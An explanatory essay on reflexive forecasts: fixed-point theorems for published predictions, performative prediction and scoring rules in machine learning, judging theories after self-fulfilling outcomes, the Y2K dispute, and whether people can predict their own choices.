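Some teachers in these experiments never believed the researchers, which lowers the measured effect. In the experiment Raudenbush describes, only 39% of the teachers expected an improvement. If a teacher's belief would raise a pupil's score by 0.3 standard deviations, but only 39% of teachers held it, the average measured effect would be about 0.12.

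An operation for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, shows how much conviction can matter. It impressed doctors until trials with sham surgery showed that it had no physical benefit. Yet patients in those trials got less relief from sham surgery than earlier patients had got from the real operation, which enthusiastic surgeons had performed as a genuine treatment. Biggs concludes that experiments give a lower bound for the effect of belief. He expects that believing a song is the most popular in the country would affect listeners far more than a ranking on an experimental website did.

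The lower bound applies only to the effect a false belief can have when people fully accept it. The total influence of false beliefs in everyday life could be smaller than experiments suggest, because most teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately. Researchers also often choose conditions that favour an effect, such as approaching teachers before they have met their class.

### From private expectations to public forecasts

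Most of these studies measured how one person's private expectations affected another person. A teacher has months to influence a pupil, while someone who reads an economic forecast may make a single decision because of it. We therefore can't use an average effect of 0.1 or 0.3 in classrooms to estimate how much a published forecast will change an election or a market.

The reasons the effects varied are more likely to carry over. Teachers ignored false information about pupils they knew well, and a wheat grower who has just inspected the neighbours' fields may ignore a forecast about the local harvest. A forecast about a new product or an unfamiliar disease could have more influence because its readers have less other evidence. An effect that depends on a mistaken first impression may also fade as people learn more, as it did with the best songs.

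It is also hard to separate accuracy from influence in forecasts of bank failures. If an analyst names ten banks that will fail and eight of them do, the analyst may have caused some of the failures or may just have read the banks' accounts carefully. Researchers could compare the eight with equally weak banks that the analyst did not name, as they compare pupils with the same earlier marks.

A small average effect can change many outcomes when many people are close to a threshold. Suppose exam scores follow a bell curve and half of the pupils would pass. If higher expectations raised every score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% would pass. If 98% would have passed anyway, the same increase would raise the pass rate only to about 99%.

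## Finding a forecast that stays accurate once published

If an economist adjusts a wheat forecast to allow for growers' reactions, the growers may react to the adjusted forecast too. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false.

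Suppose the price of wheat, in dollars a bushel, turns out to be 10 minus half the published forecast. A higher forecast leads growers to plant more, which brings the price down. If the economist publishes $4, the price is $8. Publishing $8 would have given a price of $6, and publishing $6 would have given $7. All these forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of $6.67 leads to a price of $6.67. To find this fixed point, the economist looks for a forecast *P* that equals the price it produces:

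*P* = 10 − *P*/2, so 1.5*P* = 10 and *P* = 6.67.

### The 1954 theorem

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that a fixed point must exist if the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts the same year. Both proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology.

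When the forecast is a single number, the reason is simple. Suppose the price of wheat must be between $0 and $20. A forecast of $0 can't be too high, and a forecast of $20 can't be too low. As the forecast rises from $0 to $20, the error (the forecast minus the resulting price) changes smoothly from zero or below to zero or above, so it must be zero for at least one forecast in that range.

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the economist could predict the price correctly in private, and concluded that publishing the prediction normally created no extra obstacle to accuracy.

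### Why repeated correction can fail

Buck accepted the theorem but misunderstood it. He thought a correct public forecast was possible if the forecaster's successive corrections converged to some value. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani called this "an admittedly tempting mistake".

In the first wheat example, if the economist always replaces the last forecast with the price it produced, the forecasts get closer to $6.67 each time: $4, $8, $6, $7, $6.50, $6.75 and so on. But suppose growers react more strongly, so that the price is $16 minus 1.5 times the forecast, or zero if that would be negative. The fixed point is now $6.40, but an economist who starts at $4 and corrects in the same way will publish $10, $1, $14.50, $0 and $16, then alternate between $0 and $16 forever.

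A fixed point exists at $6.40, even though these corrections never reach it. An economist who knows the reaction function can find it by algebra. Otherwise, the economist could try smaller corrections, such as publishing the midpoint between the last forecast and the price it produced. Starting from $4, this gives forecasts of $7, $6.25 and $6.44, the last of which is within four cents of the fixed point.

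The fixed point also depends on how fully people believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera points out. In the first wheat example, suppose that growers would expect a price of $4 without a forecast, and that a forecast moves their expectation only halfway from $4 to the published price. The fixed point is then $7.20. An economist who thought growers believed the forecast completely would publish $6.67, and the price would be $7.33.

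Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging in some cases, because people in it revise their expectations after making mistakes. If enough of them are "hermits", like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a "tracker", as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even when no private forecast can be, so the main difficulty is getting people to believe it.

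### When no forecast is accurate

Suppose an outbreak of a disease has an 80% chance of becoming an epidemic without widespread vaccination and a 10% chance with it. If the government will vaccinate widely only when the official forecast is 50% or more, no official forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 50% or more leads to vaccination, which lowers the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 80%.

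The smallest error comes from publishing a figure just under 50%, which is about 30 points too low. This would be a terrible choice, because the government wouldn't vaccinate anyone. Publishing 80% would be 70 points too high but would probably prevent the epidemic.

The theorem doesn't apply here because the reaction function jumps. Harel collects several arguments that such jumps are common. Karl Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 20% or 30% of the vote but not 25%. Other critics noted that voters see rounded figures, so they can't react differently to 42.88% and 42.9%. Henshel pointed out that shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they expect demand to fall suddenly at $40. He suggested that the theorem was logically sound but might not apply to anything.

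These objections show that the theorem's conditions may rarely hold exactly, but small jumps cause little error. If a single downward jump is all that prevents a fixed point, some forecast right beside the jump will be wrong by no more than about half the jump's size. In an election with a million voters, one vote changes a candidate's share by 0.0001 percentage points, which is too small an error to matter. The 70-point jump in the epidemic example matters because it comes from a threshold in government policy. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often use such thresholds, giving extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level.

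Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel classifies self-defeating reactions by whether the forecaster can predict them and whether people are trying to make the forecast fail.

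A reaction is *weak* if it is predictable and the people reacting aren't trying to make the forecast right or wrong. For example, growers who plant less wheat because an economist forecasts a low price are trying to make money. Whether a correct public forecast exists in such cases depends on whether the reaction function jumps.

A *strong* reaction is unpredictable, although again nobody is trying to make the forecast fail. Harel's example is the engineer's invention that stops the asteroid. If nobody could have foreseen the invention, nobody could have written down the reaction function, and Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is always impossible in such cases. That seems to go too far, because a fixed point may exist even if the forecaster doesn't know enough about how people will react to calculate it. A physicist who predicted that somebody would find a way to stop the asteroid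 could be right without knowing how it would be done.

In a *vicious* reaction, people want the forecast to fail. Harel models this as a game in which a scientist publishes a prediction of some quantity, and an agent who controls that quantity then chooses its value. The scientist scores a point if the two match, and the agent scores a point if they differ. The agent can always choose a different value, so the scientist always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this situation to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first, but they thought the situation was unimportant in practice.

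Harel is less sure, and imagines a government that sets the price of wheat using an economist's predictions of supply and demand. If growers deliberately produce less than the economist predicted, the shortage will make the official price look too low, and the government may raise it. Harel suggests this could help explain why shortages often follow price controls, but admits it would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

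The scientist always loses partly because the agent has complete control. If growers could only move the price between $5 and $7, an economist could safely predict a price in that range.

Probability forecasts are also harder to make wrong over a long series. Suppose an opponent makes an event happen whenever the published chance is below 50%, and prevents it otherwise. If the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50%, the event happens half the time, almost exactly as often as the forecasts imply. Perdomo proves a much more general result: a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average however people react, even if a tiny change in the forecast abruptly changes their reactions. The method chooses partly at random among different forecasting rules. But forecasts that are right on average can be useless individually. Here the forecaster says "about 50%" every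 time, although the event is certain after a forecast of 49.9% and impossible after a forecast of 50%.

### When several forecasts are accurate

Now suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 50% or more. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate. This reaction function also jumps, but upwards, and an upward jump doesn't prevent a fixed point.

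Self-fulfilling reactions make it easier to be right, and Harel concludes that they pose no special problem for prediction. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose 10% over 90%, and that choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank with three accurate forecasts. If a newspaper publishes a chance *p* of a bank run, the real chance is

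*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last part is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. However, 60% is unstable. If the newspaper published 65% and kept updating the figure to match the real chance, the figure would gradually rise to 90%. Starting from 55%, it would fall to 10%.

A forecaster can therefore end up at a particular fixed point without choosing it. In a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski imagined someone who often asks a prediction system what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The system learns the person's habits, its predictions make those habits more regular, and the person becomes easier and easier to predict.

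Beliefs that settle near a fixed point may not stay there. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the chance of an event depends on people's average belief about it. People learn from what happens but gradually discount older evidence, and they sometimes make mistakes. Their average belief appears to converge on one fixed point, but sudden reversals keep happening. The reversals become rarer if people discount old evidence more slowly.

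### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Researchers in machine learning call this subject *performative prediction*, a name from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and three colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a school that predicts which students will graduate and uses the predictions to decide who gets extra help. The help then affects who graduates.

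The 2020 paper distinguished two standards for such predictions:

- A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have been a better fit to the outcomes that this one produced. For the probability of a single event, this is the same as being a fixed point.
- A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have had a smaller average error, allowing for the different outcomes that each forecast would produce.

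Perdomo shows that a stable forecast can be far from the most accurate one. Suppose the real chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is right on average and almost perfectly stable. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every coin toss. A forecast of 0% would lead to a 1% chance of the event and an average score of 0.01. The random forecast has almost the worst possible score because it keeps the chance of the event near 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

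A company that regularly retrains a prediction system on the latest outcomes does much the same as the economist who kept correcting the wheat forecast. The 2020 paper showed that retraining leads to a stable forecast if people's reactions are mild enough. But the company may misjudge those reactions if it studies only some of the people affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both existing and potential users. In the worst case, existing users' reactions make the predictions look correct while the wider population's reactions make them false.

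### Why scoring rules can reward inaccurate forecasts

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 70% chance if there is a run. Suppose also that the chance of a run equals the published chance of failure, and that there is no run if no forecast is published. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 40%, because a 40% chance of a run gives an overall chance of failure of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

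A forecaster who wants the best (lowest) average Brier score should nevertheless publish 0%:

| Published chance | Real chance | Score from inaccuracy | Score from unpredictability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best average score by reporting what they believe. When a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score better by making the event easier to predict.

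In this case the false forecast also happens to help the bank. In the example with three accurate forecasts, announcing that a run is certain gives the best Brier score. The real chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the average score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some reaction functions, even when there is only one fixed point. They also simulated 948 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another is about that far off.

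For yes-or-no events, someone who knows a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. But such rules penalize the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so they would be impractical for paying a human forecaster or training an AI system. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, but only in a particular model that includes audits.

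Another solution is to change what the forecaster optimizes. An AI developer can train a system to match the outcomes of its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as given, instead of rewarding it for finding the best-scoring pair of forecast and outcome. Under suitable conditions, the system will settle on a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate once published. The fixed point it reaches will depend on where training started.

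### What a forecaster can publish

A forecaster who expects people to react can publish a fixed point, make a conditional forecast, publish a range or say nothing. Here is what each option would mean for the epidemic and for the bank that has a 40% fixed point:

| Option | Epidemic | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | None exists | 40% |
| Conditional forecast | 80% without vaccination, 10% with it | 20% without a run, 70% with one |
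| Range | 10% to 80% | 20% to 40% |
| No forecast | The real chance is 80% | The real chance is 20% |

**Publishing a fixed point** gives readers a number they can rely on. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and publishing an accurate forecast can do harm, since publishing 40% would double the bank's chance of failure.

**A conditional forecast** gives a separate prediction for each possible response. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under different levels of emissions, and a forecaster could give different dates for an advance in AI under different policies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast exists if publication affects the outcome only through the response named in the forecast, and nothing else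 influences both the response and the outcome.

A drawback of conditional forecasts is that readers have to work out which response is likely. The forecast can also affect that response. Depositors who read that their bank has a 70% chance of failing if there is a run may rush to withdraw their money. The forecast would still be correct, but the bank would be in more danger.

Conditional forecasts can also reward dishonesty, because people never see the outcome of the option they reject. Suppose a company will run whichever of two advertising campaigns has the better forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success, and the second has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the company runs the first campaign, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says the first campaign has a 20% chance, the company runs the second, and the score improves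 to 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues suggest paying the forecaster mainly for how well the company's decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make distorting the decision worthwhile, and to set it, the company has to know that one campaign is better than the other by at least some minimum amount. The company could instead estimate how much of the forecaster's score comes from inaccuracy and ignore the rest, but this requires several comparable cases.

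**A range** avoids the choice between several accurate forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that AI systems report the smallest range that stays correct even if readers act on only part of it. For the bank, the range starts at the baseline of 20%. Publishing 20% would raise the real chance to 30%, publishing 30% would raise it to 35%, and so on towards 40%. The range is therefore 20% to 40%.

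Heitzig aims to leave the system no freedom to favour one outcome over another. But the smallest range can leave out accurate forecasts. For the bank with accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%, the smallest range would be just 10% if that was also the chance when nobody published anything. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every accurate forecast, but depositors would learn very little from a range of 10% to 90%.

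**Publishing nothing** is best for the bank in the table, since its chance of failure stays at 20%. For the epidemic it is the worst option, because the government would never learn that it needed to vaccinate. Silence can also alarm people who were expecting a forecast.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by looking less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 researchers who predicted only the near future, before new public health measures could affect the numbers much. For the same reason, these forecasts come too late for anyone to do much about what they predict.

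## Judging a theory or a forecaster after the outcome

People use outcomes to judge forecasters and the theories behind their forecasts. This is harder when the forecast may have changed the outcome. In Kopec's story, Smith's bank collapses only because an economist, relying on a worthless theory, publishes a prediction that it will. The story raises the question of whether the collapse is evidence for the theory.

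Whether a bank's collapse supports a theory depends on how probable the collapse was if the theory is true and how probable it was if the theory is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose nobody publishes anything, and the bank has an 80% chance of collapsing if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 80/10 = 8, so a collapse would be good evidence for the theory. A ratio below 1 would count against the theory, and a ratio of 1 would make no difference.

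If the economist does publish, both probabilities have to allow for the effect of publication. Publishing a strongly self-fulfilling prediction is enough to bring about the event, so Smith's bank is certain to collapse whether the theory is true or false. The ratio is then 100/100 = 1, and the collapse is no evidence for the theory. Similarly, the failure of a strongly self-defeating prediction is no evidence against the theory behind it.

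Other evidence may still help in judging the theory. If liquidators recover enough from Smith's bank to repay every depositor, the bank was probably sound, and the theory was probably wrong even though its prediction came true.

### Three voters

When publishing a prediction only changes the probability of an event, the likelihood ratio can rise or fall. Kopec shows this with an election in which three people, A, B and C, each vote for X or Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win.

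If the analyst says nothing, each voter tosses a fair coin, voting for X on heads and Y on tails. X needs two votes. If A votes for X, X wins unless B and C both toss tails, which has a 1/4 chance, so X has a 3/4 chance of winning. If A votes for Y, X wins only if B and C both toss heads, which has a 1/4 chance. The ratio of these two chances of winning is 3.

Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker. Kopec considers three ways the voters might react:

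- **B simply votes for X, while A and C still toss coins.** If A votes for X, X already has two votes and is certain to win. If A votes for Y, the result depends on C's coin, so X has a 1/2 chance. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2.
- **A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for Y.** X is then certain to win. If A is voting for X, the others toss coins as before, and X has a 3/4 chance. The ratio is 3/4 divided by 1, which is 3/4.
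- **A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for X.** X is then certain to win. If A is voting for Y, the others toss coins, and X has a 1/4 chance. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/4, which is 4.

A's coin is fair, so the hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true. The last column of this table gives its chance of being true after X has won:

| Voters' reaction | X's overall chance of winning | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A voted for X, given that X won |
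|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X | 75% | 2 | 67% |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for Y | 87.5% | 3/4 | 43% |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for X | 62.5% | 4 | 80% |

The announcement helps X in all three versions, so the prediction is always self-fulfilling. But X's victory is weaker evidence for the hypothesis in the first version, evidence against it in the second, and stronger evidence in the third. Knowing that a forecast is reflexive therefore doesn't tell us which way to adjust the weight we give its success.

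Knowing the size of the effect isn't enough either. Suppose B votes for Y and C tosses a coin if A votes for X, but B and C both vote for X if A votes for Y. X's overall chance is 75%, as in Kopec's first version, but the ratio is 1/2 instead of 2.

A failed prediction can be just as misleading. In Kopec's second version, X can lose only if A votes for X, because otherwise B and C make sure X wins. If X loses, the prediction was false, but the hypothesis behind it is certainly true.

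These elections are artificial, but the audience's reaction to a prediction about a real bank may also depend on whether the theory is true. Suppose a theory implies that a bank is weak, and depositors who read the prediction can tell weak banks from sound ones. A weak bank might then have a 90% chance of collapsing and a sound one a 10% chance, a ratio of 9. If depositors instead panic whatever the bank's condition, the chances might be 95% and 90%, a ratio of only about 1.06.

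### Stating the conditions of the test

Philosophers in the 1960s were less worried about this problem. Buck discussed *spurious confirmation*, in which a self-fulfilling prediction makes a bad theory look right, and *spurious disconfirmation*, in which a self-defeating prediction makes a good theory look wrong. He thought social scientists could cope with both, and Grünbaum agreed in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*.

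On this relaxed view, scientists can avoid the problem by stating the conditions under which a prediction tests a theory. For example, if a predicted wheat glut doesn't happen because growers changed their plans, that doesn't count against a theory that assumed they would keep to them. Similarly, a bank's collapse during a panic doesn't support a theory about banks whose depositors are calm.

Ignoring the result works well when publication completely determines the outcome, because the result is then worthless as evidence. It works less well for Kopec's three voters. X's victory supports the hypothesis in two of the three versions and counts against it in the other, so ignoring it would waste evidence in all three. To use these results, we need to know how the voters react both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

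The relaxed view also gives forecasters an easy excuse. An economist whose forecasts keep failing can say that the audience must have reacted, unless somebody checks whether it did. It still makes sense to test a theory in private where possible, and to state in advance what would make a public test unfair.

In *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, Cejka (2022) replies to Kopec that reflexivity is a technical problem, another kind of statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove.

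A randomized experiment could separate a theory's accuracy from the effect of publishing its predictions. Suppose an agency's theory identifies 200 banks as weak, and the agency publishes the names of 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the named banks, 60% fail, compared with 20% of the unnamed weak banks and 5% of the banks the theory rated as sound. The theory is informative, because even the unnamed weak banks fail four times as often as the sound ones. Publication accounts for the difference between 20% and 60%.

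Such methods need many comparable cases, or a good substitute for them. With only Smith's bank to study, Cejka's solution is hard to apply.

### The year 2000 problem

The same difficulty affects forecasters' track records, since a warning that people heed looks wrong, while a rumour that spreads looks right.

The best-known dispute about a heeded warning concerns the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers might fail worldwide on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems, at an estimated cost of $300 billion to $500 billion. There was no widespread breakdown, but some faults still occurred, and a few were serious. Nine British hospitals used a program that miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women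 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

Either the repairs had prevented a disaster, or there had never been much danger. The mild result in places that made thorough repairs does little to show which is true. Suppose that after such repairs, the chance of a mild result was 90% if the original danger was great and 99% if it was small. The likelihood ratio is 90/99, or about 0.91, so a mild result only slightly favors the view that the danger was small. Tests on unrepaired systems and results from places that made few repairs are more useful evidence.

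In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas describes several such tests. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at one of its plants, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas had a professional interest, having led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, but these tests are direct evidence of what some systems would have done without repairs.

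The economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to places that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and many small businesses and schools made no preparations, yet they had few problems. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor faults, but thinks most of the money was wasted. He argues that, except in critical systems, people should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them.

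Evidence from before January 2000 also supports Quiggin. Anderson reported in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) on a survey of systems at Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes. Some equipment needed repair or replacement, but none of the faults found by then would have seriously disrupted the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000.

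Defenders of the repairs had an explanation for the mild results in countries that started late. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments had used to share information, noted that the cost of repairing business software had fallen from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. So countries that started late could do the same work quickly and cheaply. Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the original warnings, which implied that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. And if starting late was so much cheaper, other countries should have considered it too.

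Italy is also a weaker comparison than it first appears, because it made repairs too. The Center's figures, which Thomas quotes, suggest that in 1999 Italy spent $97 on Y2K for every telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines were a rough substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody knew. Italy's experience is therefore better evidence that the United States overspent than that it could have spent nothing.

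In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the country's estimated $100 billion of spending was justified, but called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It also reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

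The several warnings are best judged separately. The warning that large, old business systems would make serious errors without repairs was largely right, since engineers found and corrected thousands of these errors. The warning that embedded chips would bring down power supplies and transport was mostly wrong. Thomas defends the repairs but thinks that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell services and partly to get others to act.

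Few people seem to have changed their minds after the date passed quietly. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory. He had already noted that this made it safe for managers to recommend repairs. They could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, whereas a manager who had advised waiting would be blamed for any failure.

The warnings could also have been self-fulfilling. Engineers who believed them repaired computers, but members of the public who believed them might have emptied their bank accounts. The Cooperation Center reported that at least one bank did run out of cash and close for a day, which working computers would not have prevented.

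### What to record beforehand

Much of this dispute was avoidable. In July 1998, Anderson gave colleagues at Cambridge his probabilities for what Y2K would do to Britain:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable economic damage | 20% |

These figures are far easier to judge than a general warning, but they don't separate the danger from the expected response to it. The mild result suggests that Anderson overestimated the remaining risk if he assumed companies would make extensive repairs, but it is much weaker evidence about his judgement if he assumed they would make few. The later Cambridge survey was more useful in this respect because it covered what would happen if people ignored the faults.

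A forecaster should therefore record three things before publishing: who is likely to hear the forecast, how they are likely to react, and how probable the event would be without publication. Suppose an engineer plans to warn 100 companies that their payroll systems will fail in January. The engineer thinks that a system has a 60% chance of failing without repairs and a 5% chance with them, and writes down:

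| | The engineer's record |
|---|---|
| **Expected audience** | The directors of all 100 companies |
| **Expected reaction** | 80 companies will make repairs, including 30 that would have done so anyway |
| **Chance of failure without publication** | About 44% on average (30 companies at 5% and 70 at 60%) |
| **Chance of failure with publication** | 16% on average (80 companies at 5% and 20 at 60%) |

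Suppose 15 systems fail, including 11 of the 20 unrepaired ones and 4 of the 80 repaired ones. These failure rates, 55% and 5%, are very close to what the engineer expected. Someone who remembers only the warning may still think the engineer was wrong, since 85 companies had no trouble.

If only 1 of the 20 unrepaired systems fails, the unrepaired group has the same 5% failure rate as the repaired one, which suggests that the engineer greatly overestimated the danger. If 49 systems fail because only 20 companies made repairs, the engineer correctly predicted how the computers would behave but overestimated how many directors would order repairs.

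The comparison is imperfect because companies that ignored the warning may have had simpler systems. It also can't show whether 30 companies would have made repairs anyway. To check, the engineer could ask each company when it had decided to do the work. Without that information, the engineer might take credit for every failure the repairs prevented, including those at companies that needed no warning.

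The date of the record matters as much as its contents, because a forecaster who already knows the outcome can explain almost any failure by saying that people must have listened, and almost any success by saying that the event was coming anyway. If publishing the expected reaction might change that reaction, the forecaster can leave a dated copy of the record with someone else and release it once the outcome is known.

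## Predicting your own choice

While deciding whether to have red or white wine with dinner, you could ask yourself how likely you are to choose red. You would then be the forecaster, the audience and the responsive agent. You couldn't keep the forecast from its audience, and you would have complete control over whether it came true.

Some philosophers think that people who are deciding what to do cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own options. Isaac Levi's phrase for this thesis is *deliberation crowds out prediction*. Wolfgang Spohn had defended the idea in 1977, writing that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to suppose that people have subjective probabilities for things under their own control.

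The thesis applies only to the choice you are making now. A friend at the table can think there is a 70% chance that you will order red wine, and you could have thought so too this morning, before you started deciding. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, you have to regard each option as a real possibility while you are choosing. On the strong version, you shouldn't give either option any probability, even 50%. Most of the dispute concerns the strong version.

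### Betting on your own choice

One argument for the thesis starts from a common way of measuring credence. Ignoring any dislike of risk, if you think there is a 70% chance of rain, you would pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, and up to $70 for one that returns $100. The highest percentage of the prize you would pay is your *betting rate*, and it matches your credence.

Now suppose you prefer red wine to white by $3, so you would drink white instead if someone paid you more than $3. Here is what a bet on choosing white would be worth to you:

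| Prize if you choose white | Most you would pay for the bet | Implied betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Nothing | 0% |
| $10 | $7 | 70% |
| $100 | $97 | 97% |

The $2 prize is too small to make you switch, so you would never collect it, but the $10 prize is large enough. If you paid $6 for that bet and chose white, you would be $4 ahead, which more than makes up for drinking the wine you like less. The betting rate depends on the size of the prize, so it can't measure how likely you thought you were to choose white.

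A bet that pays $10 if you order red is worth the full $10 to you, because you can order red and collect. Your betting rate for red is therefore 100%. Adding the 70% rate for a $10 bet on white gives 170%, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive options can't add up to more than 100%.

Spohn thought that people's credences show in their willingness to bet, so he concluded that people have none about their own current options. Levi drew a different conclusion from the 100% rate for red. If that rate were your credence, you would be certain that you will choose red. White would no longer be a real possibility, so the rule "choose the better option" would have nothing to rule out.

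Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, accepted that bets can't measure these credences but denied that this shows they don't exist. An example in Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) supports him. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. The bet would be a bad measure of his original credence because it would change the outcome, as bets can also do when traders can influence the events they bet on.

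Rabinowicz also objected to Levi's calculation, arguing that people who doubt they will choose red should hesitate to pay $10 for a bet that can pay no more than $10. Levi replied that this describes people who lack control over their choice. Someone in control chooses the wine and the bet together, so "take the bet and order red" is a single option, and there is no doubt about which wine they will order if they choose it. Someone who doesn't control which wine they will get can have an ordinary betting rate, but they are then predicting rather than deliberating.

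Even if Levi is right about the bet, his argument works only if you are certain that you will choose the better wine. Hájek points out that rational people can doubt their own rationality. They may also have to deliberate to find out which option is better, and until they finish, either could turn out to be the one they choose.

In his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi also conceded that assigning probabilities to your own options is not incoherent. He objected only that such probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in deciding. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether these probabilities have a use.

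### What the probability could be used for

Spohn argued that a decision maker compares the options and picks the one he likes most, "be its probability as it may". To choose a wine, you need to know how much you would enjoy each one, and you can't learn that from the probability that you will choose red.

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines you lying in bed and judging that you will probably stay there. If you take this prediction as a convincing reason to get up, you will probably get up, which undermines the prediction and so removes your reason. The prediction is also not a good reason to stay in bed, since you can make it false by getting up.

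The philosopher James Joyce agreed in 2002 that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thought that people's credences about their own decisions help explain how deliberation leads to action. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model. In this model, as you come to see red as the better choice, you become more confident that you will decide on red, and when you are certain, you have decided. Your growing confidence provides its own evidence because a belief about your own decision can be self-fulfilling, whereas forming a belief about the weather this way would be wishful thinking.

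In this model, certainty that you will choose red and certainty that you will choose white are both fixed points, because either belief would make itself true. As in the bank example, where more than one forecast could be accurate, you can't use accuracy to decide which to choose, so you have to decide by preference.

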